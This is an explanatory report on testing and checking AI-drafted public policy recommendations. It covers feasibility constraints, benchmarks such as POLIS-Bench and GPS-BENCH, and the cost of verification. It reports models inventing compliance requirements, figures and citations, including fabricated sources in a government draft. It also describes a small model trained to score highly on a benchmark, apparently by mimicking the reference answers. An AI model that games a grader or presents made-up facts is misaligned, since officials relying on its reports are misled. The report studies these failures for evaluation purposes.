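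**Fit with running programmes.** A recommendation needs to account for the existing programmes it would duplicate, depend on or compete with. Departments keep lists of their programmes, but the officials who run them know much more. When the ministry in Mantio listed 42 obstacles facing businesses in its chosen sector, it found that earlier policies or projects had already dealt with some of them. In the homelessness memo, rent subsidies and supportive housing might both need the same few cheap flats. If the city already runs a rent subsidy, the new scheme could end up competing with it for those flats.

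### Why hard constraints come before scores

An analyst could add these criteria to the memo's weighted scores, but that would be a mistake. Suppose the city turns out to have no legal power to run supportive housing. The analyst adds "legal power" as a criterion with a weight of 0.1, and shrinks the other weights so that they add up to 0.9. Supportive housing scores 0 for legal power, and shelters score 10:

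Supportive housing: (0.9 × 6.8) + (0.1 × 0) = 6.12

Shelters: (0.9 × 5.6) + (0.1 × 10) = 6.04

The memo still recommends the option the city has no power to carry out. A weight of 0.2 would fix this memo, but another such option with a bigger lead could still be recommended.

A missing legal power is a hard constraint, which rules an option out however well it scores on everything else. To represent that in the formula, the analyst has to multiply instead of add:

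V = S × g₁ × g₂ × … × g₆

S is the weighted score, and each g records whether the option passes (1) or fails (0) one of the six tests. A single failed test makes V zero. In practice, it is simpler to skip the formula, test the options first, and score only the ones that pass.

HM Treasury similarly recommends that officials first agree on "critical success factors", which an option must have to succeed. The five standard factors are that the option meets the objectives and fits with other policies, offers value for money, has suppliers who can do the work, is affordable, and is achievable. Officials rate choices that fail on these factors as red and drop them before any detailed comparison. The factors must be "crucial, not merely desirable", because otherwise an official could eliminate a good option early for lacking something inessential.

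This distinction is easy to blur. *Workshop #3*, a set of teaching notes on evaluation criteria, separates practical criteria such as legality and political acceptability from evaluative ones such as efficiency. But its homelessness example lists political feasibility as a secondary criterion, next to cost-effectiveness and fairness.

The staffing problem in the memo is currently a hard constraint, but it depends on four numbers that somebody might be able to change. Hiring 19 caseworkers a year instead of 10 would help less than it seems, because the team would be complete just as the money ran out. A longer grant, a smaller scheme, or a charity that already employs caseworkers would help more. So when an option fails a test, the analyst should also record who could lift the constraint and how long that would take.

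Whether an institution will consent to a recommendation is often too uncertain for a yes-or-no answer. *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (Dror, 1969) defines feasibility partly as a probability and partly as a range of options that depends on timing. Suppose one scheme would be worth 100 to the city and has a 30 per cent chance of getting through the council, while another would be worth 40 and has a 60 per cent chance. If a failed attempt has a value of zero, the expected values are 30 and 24. A rule that rejected every option with less than an even chance would exclude the first scheme, even though its expected value is higher. Pass-or-fail tests are best kept for yes-or-no limits, such as whether the city has the necessary legal power.

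### How the odds fall as agreements add up

Probabilities of consent shrink quickly when a plan needs many people to agree. Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) is a study of how the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, tried to create jobs for the long-term unemployed in Oakland, California. The book's best-known calculation concerns a programme that needs 70 separate agreements. If each has the same probability p, and none affects the others, the chance of getting all 70 is p multiplied by itself 70 times:

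P = p⁷⁰

P is about 49 per cent if each agreement is 99 per cent likely, and about 3 per cent if each is 95 per cent likely. A programme that almost everyone is happy to approve therefore has roughly even odds at best, which is why the book's subtitle calls it amazing that federal programmes work at all.

But some of them do work, so the calculation must leave something out. Elinor Bowen's reply, *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982), points out that agreements affect one another and that a refusal need not be final. Officials can try again, combine several approvals into a package, create a bandwagon so that early agreements make later ones more likely, or cut the policy down.

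An invented example shows how much this matters. If officials need 70 agreements and each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance of getting all 70 is about 3 per cent. If they can make a second request to anyone who refuses, with the same odds, each agreement fails only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to about 84 per cent. If they instead combine the 70 into seven packages of ten, each with a 95 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 70 per cent.

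These figures are optimistic. A hospital that refused to take part because it has no spare psychiatrists will probably refuse again next month. A council member may reject a whole package over one item. Agreements that depend on one another may also succeed or fail together.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the original model and concluded that its result depends on its assumptions, its probabilities have no empirical basis, and the model fits only one special case of implementation. Bowen's methods make success more likely, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the real probabilities.

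An analyst therefore shouldn't put "49 per cent" in a memo, but counting the agreements and noting which ones depend on others is still useful. If the hospital will commit staff only once the council has voted for the scheme, the city should go to the council first. A simpler version of the scheme that needs four agreements instead of ten has a real advantage, although it would never show up under "people helped" or "low cost".

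### A form for each recommendation

Language models easily write sentences like "The city should work with partners to expand supportive housing," which leave out who should do what, and when. Politicians are sometimes vague on purpose. Weaver (2012) describes governments that fund and announce policies with many important details undecided, in some cases because a lack of detail seemed desirable before an election. An AI-drafted paper can be just as vague without anyone intending it.

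Models can also produce advice that is detailed but not specific enough to the place. *Can we trust large language models to summarize food policy research papers* (2023) warned that models of that time might overlook local conditions and suggest similar policies for very different regions.

One remedy is to make the draft fill in a short form for each recommendation. Suppose the city cuts its scheme to 120 flats, and one caseworker can look after ten tenants. On paper, the existing 12 caseworkers are enough. The form might look like this:

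| Entry | Answer for 120 flats | What a model can supply | What needs someone inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Head of outreach, housing department | The job title, from an organisation chart | Whether that person will take it on |
| Under what power | The charter's clause on housing services | The clause and its wording | A city lawyer's view that it covers this scheme |
| With what money and staff | A grant for 18 months, then unknown. 12 caseworkers, current workload unknown | The grant's terms and the staffing list | Whether the money and the people are really free |
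| Whose consent | Council votes in March. Landlord has agreed. Hospital not yet asked | The list of formal approvals | The agreements themselves |
| By when | 60 flats occupied by month 6, all 120 by month 12 | A draft timetable that fits the deadlines | Whether staff can meet those dates |
| What would show that it is failing | Fewer than 30 flats occupied by month 6 | Suggested warning signs | The figure at which someone would change or stop the scheme |

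The two unknowns are the most useful entries. The tenants are moving into permanent flats, but no one has agreed to pay their caseworkers after month 18. Shrinking the scheme solved the recruitment problem but not this funding problem. The caseworkers' current workload is also unknown, and if they are busy, the smaller scheme has no staff either.

Without further instruction, a model may well fill those boxes with plausible entries. The instructions should therefore allow "unknown" as an answer and require a source for every other entry, either a document the reader can open or a named person and the date they were asked. Fit with other programmes has no separate row, but anyone who finds out how the 12 caseworkers spend their time will learn a good deal about it.

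A model that can search the city's files could do much of the third column well, and faster than a junior analyst. It can find the original problem with the 40 caseworkers just by comparing the grant's end date with the recruitment figures. It will be less reliable when the files are out of date, since a staffing list from January won't show that three people left in May.

Consent is the hardest entry for a model to fill in, although a model can help people prepare to seek it. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which researchers wrote resource limits and "virtual stakeholders" into their prompts. The simulated stakeholders criticised a draft policy, the model revised it, and they criticised it again. This produced a more detailed draft strategy for reducing violent crime than a plain request did, though RAND considers such drafts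 suitable only for starting a discussion. Simulating a hospital manager could alert a city to the hospital's worry about losing nurses before the two meet, but only the real manager can agree to lend the nurses.

A model can easily fill the last row with "monitor outcomes regularly", which commits nobody to anything. A useful entry gives a number and a date that come early enough for someone to act. Weaver's checklist of implementation problems pairs them with warning signs and possible responses, and a model could use it to draft a first version of the entry. The official who would have to stop the scheme should choose the final figure, because that official will be tempted to explain it away in month 6.

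### Whether these tests favour the status quo

Existing programmes easily pass most of these tests because they already have a legal basis, a budget and staff, and anyone who might have blocked them has agreed or given up. New proposals nearly always lack at least one of these. An analyst who drops every option that fails a test will therefore tend to recommend what the city already does, and will give anyone with a veto a lot of control over which options the mayor sees. Bardach's students set aside a carbon tax because they thought it politically unviable. They may have been right about the politics, but their report could also have made the tax seem even less worth trying.

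This objection has some merit, and the usual procedure can make the problem worse. Under the Green Book, "business as usual" is always shortlisted as a benchmark, while every other option must first meet the proposal's objectives. The exemption makes sense, but readers may forget that business as usual did not have to meet those objectives. The Green Book does warn that carrying on as now has its own costs and risks, and may even be unacceptable.

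So the current arrangements should have a form too. If the city's shelters have a lease that ends next year, two unfilled management jobs and a neighbour who is suing, for example, then carrying on as now also needs money, staff and consent that the city doesn't have.

Testing the parts of an option separately also helps. In HM Treasury's method, officials give separate ratings to a proposal's scope, the type of solution, who delivers it, how fast it starts and who funds it. For supportive housing, delivery by city employees might be rated red, while delivery by a charity with its own caseworkers is rated green. The city can then drop its own recruitment plan and keep the housing. A model that writes three complete packages and scores each as a whole will miss this, unless someone asks it to rate the parts separately.

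*Building State Capability* goes further, arguing that reformers who lack authority, acceptance or ability should start by building whatever is missing rather than drop the reform. Its main example is Sweden's budget system. From the 1960s, technical experts in the finance ministry tried one imported reform after another, and most of them failed. An economic crisis followed in 1991, and the deficit reached about 11 per cent of GDP. A group of budget experts then used an international index to show members of parliament that Sweden's budget system ranked second from bottom, level with Italy and Greece.

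The reformers began where they already had political support and some experience, with a new budget calendar and clearer rules on spending by local and central government. Other changes, including laws that moved budget responsibilities from parliament to the finance ministry, took another five to ten years. A strict feasibility test in 1990 would have rejected those laws, rightly at the time. The case was chosen for the book after its outcome was known, and the Swedes weren't using the book's method, so it doesn't prove that the method works. But it does show that a reform that fails the test can become feasible within a few years.

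An analyst can sometimes design a policy so that more people accept it. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, starts from the idea that a policy's chance of adoption depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. He uses ten pieces of environmental legislation to examine how phasing a policy in, or coupling it with other legislation, can spread the benefits and costs. He also discusses manipulating uncertainty, which may well win votes but is hard to reconcile with an analyst's duty to inform people. The city could open its first flats in a district that wants them, or put supportive housing in the same bill as a rent subsidy that more voters would use.

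None of this removes the bias completely. An official who dislikes a reform can always say there is no staff for it, and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise. A "no" on the form should therefore need as much evidence as a "yes". Majone's rule helps because it requires opponents to name the specific constraint, which others can then check.

The paper should also keep the best option that failed, with the reason it failed and the name of whoever could change that. Readers may have powers that the analyst lacks. A city analyst treats the 18-month grant as a fixed limit, but the mayor may be able to call the state's housing secretary and get it extended by three years.

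## What tests of machine-drafted recommendations have found

Nobody seems to have measured how often model-drafted plans, such as a homelessness plan, suit the cities that receive them. Researchers have instead asked experts to judge models' advice, tested models on questions about policy documents, and compared models' forecasts with what happened to real bills.

### How experts rate the advice

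In *The End of the Policy Analyst?* (2024), Safaei and Longo asked two panels of retired senior public servants, who had spent years reading briefing notes, to judge a new set. Software had written some of the notes, people had written others, and people had edited the rest from a machine's draft. Only one panel knew about the software, so comparing the panels could show whether judges were biased for or against machine writing. The software of the time couldn't produce useful briefings on its own, although the judges' comments suggested that its notes might help a human analyst. Models have changed so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest.

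*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025) offers a more informative comparison, on social security in China. The researchers started with all 61 papers that the journal *Chinese Social Security Review* published in 2024. They dropped papers with no new findings or only vague recommendations, then picked ten of the remaining 28 at random while trying to cover as many topics as possible. They removed the recommendations from each paper and gave the remaining text to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with web search switched off. Three experts then ranked the models' recommendations and the original ones without knowing the source of each set.

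DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers and second for the other. GPT-4o came last for nine. The human authors were usually in between.

A paper on delivery riders and couriers suggests why DeepSeek-R1 did so well. The human authors proposed, for example, that low earners should join one insurance scheme and higher earners another. DeepSeek-R1 added numbers, proposing that workers earning less than 60 per cent of the local average wage be allowed to pay pension contributions on a reduced base, and that companies that dodged contributions be fined two to three times what they owed. It also proposed self-service terminals at delivery stations and a timetable running from the first year to beyond the fifth.

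The experts ranked DeepSeek-R1's proposals first and praised them as systematic, specific and original, but thought they would meet more resistance, cost more and carry more risk than the human authors' proposals. An official who saw only the rankings might conclude that DeepSeek-R1 gives better advice than specialists, and miss several weaknesses that help decide whether an institution can use it.

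DeepSeek-R1's recommendations for couriers included a feasibility assessment, which described the fiscal cost as controllable, the technology as mature and the likely social resistance as low. The assessment was not based on consultation with a finance ministry or a delivery company.

GPT-4o's advice was vaguer. For a paper on disabled elderly people, it recommended more community care stations and professional carers but didn't mention that China is short of about 3 million qualified care workers. The homelessness memo had the same flaw, since it recommended supportive housing without counting the caseworkers.

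One flaw in the experiment is that DeepSeek-R1, which came out best, had rewritten the human recommendations it was compared with. Models tend to write in bullet points and academics in paragraphs, which would have shown the experts who wrote what, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 condense the human recommendations into bullet points. Other people checked that the meaning had survived, but the shortening may still have removed reasons and caveats that make advice practical. DeepSeek-R1 also came out in January 2025, so its training text may have included some of the papers. And three experts judging ten papers can't settle much, as Ke and colleagues more or less acknowledge by calling the study exploratory.

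Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, tested advice on homelessness. They wrote decision scenarios for four cities, with policy choices based on the capability approach, which judges a policy by what it enables people to do and be. The models' recommendations varied when compared with those of local experts. For one location, the researchers also simulated the recommended policies in an agent-based model, in which many individuals each follow a set of rules, and compared the social effects of the models' choices with those of the experts' choices.

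The simulation tests more than whether experts like a plan, but it can only reveal problems that its rules allow for. If simulated cities can hire caseworkers instantly, a plan that would fail for lack of caseworkers will look fine. The expert side of the comparison is also limited, since the January 2026 revision added only a second expert's answers to the local scenarios. Le Coz and colleagues conclude that models could offer useful insights if people with local knowledge check and adapt them.

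*Street-Level AI* (2025) describes a test in which models compared applicants for homelessness services two at a time to decide who should get help first. The researchers combined these comparisons into full rankings. The rankings had almost no correlation with the official scoring systems, and in some cases a negative one. They also predicted poorly who actually got help.

This shows that an unadapted model doesn't reproduce the priorities of an existing service. It doesn't prove that the models ranked people badly, because the official scores or the caseworkers could be wrong. But a plan that assumed the model's priorities would conflict with what the caseworkers were already doing, unless somebody intended to change their practice.

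Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, compared a final rule drafted by a model with the one the US Department of Transportation issued. The model's recommendations depended too much on how many commenters supported a position and too little on how good their evidence was. Its explanations were also too cursory for an agency that has to justify its rules. The model did better at summarising the comments, which Raso thinks could save staff a lot of time and make them less likely to overlook an important comment.

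An agency that relied on a draft like this would be easy to manipulate, since anyone can now use a language model to write 5,000 objections. But the test covered only one rule and one model, from January 2025 or earlier. A newer model instructed to ignore the number of comments might do much better. An agency could check this by duplicating some comments and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

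### Questions about policy documents

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers also build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. The simplest ones test a model's reading comprehension.

RAND built a test from the kind of report it produces. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems claims about research reports and asked how faithful each claim was to its source. The systems chose from six answers instead of just true or false, so that the test could separate problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions. The systems chose the right answer 48 to 54 per cent of the time.

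The 54 per cent score is well above the roughly 17 per cent expected from random guessing if all six answers were equally common, but far too low for an official to hand over the checking of a draft. Suppose a report found that rent subsidies reduced evictions in two cities out of three, and a draft states that "rent subsidies reduce evictions". A reader could call that partly inaccurate or a reasonable inference, but the benchmark counts only one answer as right. Some of the systems' errors may be near misses of this sort, which matter less than calling an invented claim true. Abdurahaman and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and suggest trying newer reasoning models, so 54 per cent may not be the limit of what models can do.

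PolicyBench is much larger, with about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy. In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to test eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Some questions ask for a fact, such as the date of a policy. Others test whether the model understands the ideas, interests and institutions behind a policy, or can apply the policy to a case.

The models did worst on plain facts (42 to 62 per cent correct) and best on applying policies (66 to 80 per cent). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, at 66.34 per cent. The models were good at calculations and at concrete scenarios with clear rules, and weaker on abstract questions about ideas and institutions. So a model could probably calculate who qualifies for a rent subsidy if someone supplied the rules, but an official would have more reason to doubt its account of why the housing department and the hospital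 disagree.

About 700 of the PolicyBench questions concern the procedures and institutions that put a policy into practice. These questions are about as close as the benchmark gets to testing applicability, and they cover only what someone has written down.

*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find and interpret a clause, propose a solution to a concrete problem, and judge whether something complies with a policy. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate of the eleven general models tested, at 77 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 70. Judging compliance was the hardest task, with average scores of 56 per cent on Chinese policies and 60 per cent on English ones. In one case, a policy text did not spell out its compliance requirements, and two smaller models invented some, including one about data privacy. A city that relied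 on such an answer could rule out a lawful option because of a requirement that doesn't exist.

These results also cast doubt on Ke and colleagues' suggestion that DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o in the social security study because its Chinese developers had trained it on more local material. Reasoning may explain much of the lead, since DeepSeek-R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without the extra training in reasoning, scored only 52 per cent on POLIS-Bench.

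Writing a policy brief is closer to an analyst's work than answering test questions is. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) collected 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published a brief for policymakers, and built 18 tasks from these pairs and some existing test questions. They tested 13 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok, and concluded that even advanced ones had substantial room for improvement. In the examples that experts reviewed, the models left out central findings, invented numbers, wrote too technically for the audience and made vague recommendations poorly supported by the evidence.

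### What a model can judge

A benchmark can produce thousands of written answers, and somebody or something has to mark them. Older methods count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Others try to compare meanings. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, v, and calculates

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) ÷ (|v₁| × |v₂|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. "The city may fund shelters" and "the city may not fund shelters" can score as very similar by either method, although only the first lets the city act. On POLIS-Bench, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity score of all the general models (0.71) and the lowest accuracy (40 per cent). Yang and colleagues explain that such models can score well on similarity by repeating clauses from the policy. Wu and colleagues likewise found that two common similarity scores did not reflect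 the quality of a brief.

Researchers often use another language model as the judge. The judge in POLIS-Bench marks an answer correct if its main idea agrees with the reference answer, the reference supports its explanation, and it adds nothing the reference doesn't cover. This works well when a question has one right answer, already in a document. A model judge could also check whether a recommendation names someone to carry it out, gives a date and cites a document that contains the claim.

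Grading against a reference answer works badly when a good answer can differ from the reference. Suppose the reference says the city should hire 28 caseworkers, and a model suggests paying a charity that already employs caseworkers. The model's plan may be better, but a judge following the POLIS-Bench rules should mark it wrong.

Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) describe a Cardiff University dataset in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*. They took 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. They then gave GPT-4o, Cohere's Command R+ and Meta's Llama 3 8B the evidence behind each recommendation and asked the models to write their own.

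According to one piece of evidence, professionals should have explored a family's key relationships, perhaps by drawing a family tree. The human reviewers recommended that a body called SHIELD produce a seven-minute briefing on professional curiosity, with a small working group in charge, and refresh its website. No model could have deduced this from the evidence, which mentions neither SHIELD nor its website. A recommendation to train social workers to draw family trees would have been sensible but would have scored poorly for agreement with the human version. It would also have lacked the reviewers' knowledge of who was available to do the work, which made their version applicable.

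Edwards and colleagues measured agreement with the human recommendation, and also asked five experts to rate 240 recommendations on criteria such as whether each made sense given the evidence. The experts used the same three-point scale as the model judges. When the researchers compared the two methods, they found discrepancies. Any agency that plans to use a model judge should make a similar comparison, since otherwise it won't know what the judge's scores mean.

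In some studies, the models being tested also act as judges. All three Cardiff models judged agreement. The four models that judged answers to PolicyBench's open-ended questions were all among the eleven being tested, and one was the overall winner. Two of the four, chosen at random, judged each answer. This limits the advantage of any one model, but wouldn't help if all the judges liked the same kind of smooth, generic answer.

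A model can also learn to write answers that a judge scores highly. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,500 questions made the same way as their test questions. Its accuracy rose from about 53 per cent to about 96 per cent, far above DeepSeek-R1, while its score on a difficult science test stayed at 37 per cent. The training clearly helped it to stick to the policy text and drop needless summaries, which would be valuable in an office. But it probably reached that accuracy by learning to write answers that look like the reference answers, since 2,500 examples seem too few to make a small model a better policy analyst than every large one.

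A human or machine judge can mark the statement "the hospital has agreed" as clear and relevant, but can't tell from the text alone whether it is true.

### Forecasts checked against the record

Researchers can avoid the problem of judges by having a model forecast whether a bill will pass and whom it will hurt, then comparing the forecast with what happened. Such tests bear directly on consent, because an analyst who asks a model about the politics of a plan is asking for a forecast.

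*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, built from 1,233 laws, bills and other policy measures on AI. For 679 cases, people recorded which groups were involved, what they did and how the measure affected them. The main results use only cases from 2024 onwards. The main forecaster is a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, more than three years old when the benchmark appeared in September 2026. The researchers chose it because its training data stopped in September 2021, so in principle it couldn't have read about the outcomes.

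They scored forecasts of adoption by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the forecaster's accuracy on adopted measures and its accuracy on failed ones. A forecaster that always answers "failed" scores 0.5.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The bill | 0.80 |
| Only the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| The bill and earlier events | 0.89 |

A simple statistical rule that uses only where a measure comes from scores 0.86, which is higher than 0.80. The rule does well because adoption rates differ so much from place to place. Only 14 of the 558 bills related to AI in the US Congress since 2015 became law, while policies from other countries often enter a collection because a government adopted them. In a hypothetical test with 100 American bills, 86 of which failed, and 100 foreign measures, 86 of which were adopted, someone who always answered "failed" for the American bills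 and "adopted" for the rest would score 0.86 without reading any of them.

Adding dated events from before the bill raises the model's score to 0.89. Le and colleagues think these events provide information about timing and political pressure that isn't in the bill's text. For example, a bill against faked videos has better prospects just after a scandal about one. But the model still scored only 0.03 higher than the rule that uses none of this information.

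The 0.80 may also be too high. The model saw each bill's name and a summary. The researchers removed phrases such as "signed into law", but they report that the summaries still reveal the outcome for most American bills. When models saw only the titles of 329 American bills, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.55 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.51, hardly better than guessing. These scores may understate the models' ability, because a title gives little information. The cut-off date also did not fully protect the test, since in a separate check GPT-3.5 could supply four out of six facts about outcomes from 2023 or later.

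For a cleaner test, the researchers have recorded forecasts for 68 bills that were still pending, and will score the forecasts after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The benchmark also tests whether a model can identify which of 34 groups, such as insurers or state legislatures, a policy would materially affect. On average, the correct answer contains about five groups. Given the whole list at once, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 on F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. A model would score about the same if it named ten groups, including three of the five affected. An analyst who relied on that list would consult seven groups that the policy would not materially affect and miss two that it would.

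The models did better at predicting whether a group would gain or lose. GPT-3.5 scored 0.77 and the other two models 0.71, while always giving the more common answer scored 0.39. However, the prompt had already listed the affected groups. An analyst with a new proposal has no such list and would have to rely on the model's much weaker predictions of which groups are affected.

Predicting what each group would do was harder still. Models could choose from 15 actions, such as complying, lobbying or going to court. Given an outline of each group's past actions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.24, twice the 0.12 scored by assuming that every group complies. It correctly predicted only about 1 per cent of the cases in which a group did nothing, so a city that trusted such forecasts would prepare for disputes with many groups that were not going to act.

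Simulated stakeholders made most of the forecasts worse. When separate copies of GPT-3.5 each spoke for one group, the score for gains and losses fell from 0.77 to 0.65, and the copies claimed far too often that a measure affected them. Letting them exchange messages for three rounds raised the score to 0.70. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on advanced chip exports to China, ten simulated parties sent one another 270 arguments and none changed its position. Agreement among virtual stakeholders like RAND's is therefore weak evidence about real stakeholders.

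Training on real records helped more than role-play did. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, improved from 0.60 to 0.72 at predicting gains and losses after it was trained on past measures and their effects. This suggests that a city with good records of who opposed which scheme might get better forecasts than these general models produced. Those records would still leave out private deals, and Le and colleagues warn that their own data cover public lobbying and lawsuits better than private negotiation.

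### How much the old models matter

Among the tests whose models are named, none evaluated a model released in 2026. The social security study and the Cardiff study both used GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. Le and colleagues used a 2026 model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only to translate documents.

Published scores probably underrate current models by a lot on questions about documents. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within weeks of each other, yet their scores on POLIS-Bench differed by 25 percentage points. An official choosing a tool in late 2026 would learn more from trying fifty questions about the department's own rules than from any of these averages.

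Forecasts of political effects improved much less with newer models. On an earlier version of GPS-Bench with 18 groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.79 at predicting gains and losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released more than two years later, scored 0.82, even though its training data may have included the outcomes. Their scores for identifying the affected groups were 0.66 and 0.71. These results come from one benchmark on one subject, and Sonnet 4.5 is no longer new, but they are what one would expect if the missing information is mostly unrecorded.

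### Which tests measure applicability

The tests cover the six criteria for applicability unevenly:

| Test | What it scores | Applicability criteria it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safaei and Longo | Usefulness of briefing notes | None separately |
| Ke and colleagues | Experts' rankings and comments | Money, capacity, consent and time, in the comments only |
| Le Coz and colleagues | Agreement with local experts, and simulated effects | None directly |
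| *Street-Level AI* | Agreement with official scores and real allocations | Fit with a running programme |
| Raso | A drafted rule against the real one | None directly |
| Abdurahaman and colleagues | Faithfulness of claims to reports | None |
| Bao and colleagues | Answers about policies | Legal authority and procedure, as written |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers about policies, including compliance | Legal authority, as written |
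| Wu and colleagues | Quality of policy briefs | None separately |
| Edwards and colleagues | Fit with the evidence and with human recommendations | None directly |
| Le and colleagues | Adoption, groups affected, gains and losses | Consent, from public records |

The biggest gap in the tests concerns money and staff. Experts commented on both in the Chinese study, but no test gave a model a real organisation's budget and staffing list and checked whether the model's recommendation fitted them. Such a test would be fairly easy to build, because a finance officer could mark the answers.

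None of these tests followed a machine-drafted recommendation to implementation. The closest is a small pilot, described in an appendix by Le and colleagues, that sorts policy failures into seven types, such as rules that don't cover the people they need to and obligations that nobody enforces. Its labels matched the findings of official inquiries for eight of eleven past failures. But these were failures of human policies, and the pilot was less reliable at identifying which weakness to repair. The researchers list effects on jobs and prices as future work.

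Following a recommendation to the end takes so long that the results may come too late to help anyone choose a model. By the end of the 20-month supportive housing plan, the model that drafted it would be nearly two years old. An agency could learn something sooner by checking the early steps. Six months after adopting the housing plan, it would know whether the new posts had been filled, whether the hospital had lent its nurses and how many of the promised flats had permits.

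## How people check a draft, and why checking fails

A city official who owes the mayor a machine-drafted memo on homelessness by Friday can't wait six months to see whether the city fills the new posts. The usual safeguard is to have somebody check the memo first. How much this helps depends on what the memo claims, because some claims take a minute to check, some take weeks, and a few are impossible to check.

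### What a check can settle

| A line from the draft | What the checker has to establish | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| "A 2021 study followed 400 tenants." | That the study exists | Anyone with a library catalogue |
| "It found that supportive housing halved their hospital admissions." | That the study supports the sentence | Someone who reads the study |
| "The city charter permits the scheme." | That the law covers this case | A lawyer |
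| "No city has run such a scheme without caseworkers." | That no exception exists anywhere | Someone who repeats the whole search |
| "The city should put its worst-off residents first." | Nothing, because it is a normative judgement | The mayor, who adopts or rejects it |

A clerk or a simple program can check a citation, because it either matches a real work or doesn't. Models produce fabricated citations, which refer to works that don't exist, because references follow a regular pattern. A plausible surname, year and journal are easy to predict even when no such article exists.

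The second line takes longer because even if the study is real, it may have followed people who had already left the street, or counted only the tenants who stayed for the whole programme. In RAND's test of this kind of checking, AI systems chose the right description of a claim only about half the time, so an official who wants to use a newer model for it should test that model first.

Broader legal claims are harder for a lawyer to check. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher points out that an agency lawyer can decide whether a model has read one court decision correctly, but would have a much harder time verifying that a rule is consistent with every relevant precedent.

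For the last line, a checker can only ask whose view it is.

### When checking costs as much as the work

Ascher proposes that agencies shouldn't use a model's output when checking it would take about as much effort as doing the analysis from scratch, or more.

Suppose an official needs three hours to summarise a long evaluation by hand and 40 minutes to check a model's summary against it. The model saves over two hours. But suppose a model's draft includes the claim that no city has run supportive housing without caseworkers. A proper search might take three weeks, and checking the claim takes just as long, because the exception could be in any study missing from the draft. The model then saves time only if the official skips the check.

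A claim that an exception exists is easy to check, even if the exception was hard to find. If a model reports that a particular city staffed its scheme with volunteers, an editor can call the city to confirm it. Models are therefore better suited to finding exceptions than to certifying that there are none. An editor can often make a sweeping claim checkable by narrowing it. "None of the 14 evaluations we found describes a scheme without caseworkers" is weaker than a claim about all schemes, but someone can check 14 evaluations in a day or two.

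One difficulty with the rule is that it compares the model with a careful analysis that might never happen. Thousands of people may comment on a proposed regulation, and a small office may be unable to read all the comments closely. Ascher is unsure whether the rule permits a model to summarise them. A court can strike down a regulation because the agency failed to answer an important comment, and verifying the summary may mean rereading every comment. Agencies could test the tool on an old set of comments that staff have already analysed, or check whether the new summary includes comments that staff independently consider important. These tests show how good the tool usually is, but they can't show that the new summary missed nothing.

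British officials set time aside to check the output of the government's Consult tool. During a 2025 review of the water sector, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, about eleven times as long as the sorting took. Stokel-Walker reports these figures, which come from the government itself.

Even so, 22 hours is less than two seconds per response, so experts working one at a time can't have read them all. At a minute each, they could have read 1,320, or about 2.6 per cent. A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate how often Consult puts a response under the wrong theme, but it can easily miss rare arguments. If ten people made the same important point and Consult lost it, the sample would have only about a 23 per cent chance of including any of their responses.

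Ascher also argues that an agency should generate only as much text as its reviewers have time to check. Three reviewers with ten hours a week each can spend a total of three hours on each of ten memos. If a model makes it easy to write 40, either 30 memos wait or each one gets 45 minutes. The second choice looks better in the statistics because all 40 memos go out with a reviewer's initials.

An office can keep much of the benefit of using a model under this cap if its former writers spend their spare time checking. Suppose a memo used to take 12 hours to write and three to check. With a model it takes one hour to write and, because nobody in the office composed it, five to check. The same staff can then produce two and a half times as many memos. The office loses the benefit only if it cuts the writers and keeps the same few reviewers. Ascher notes that the Trump administration is shrinking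 the federal workforce while trying to change a great many regulations.

### Fabricated references in official documents

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for public comment on 10 April. About two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that some of the academic journals the draft cited were "completely fictitious". According to the technology site TechCentral, News24 also found that some authors credited in the draft had never written on the topics in question. The civil rights group Article One counted at least six fabricated sources among the 67 in the bibliography, the news site iAfrica reports.

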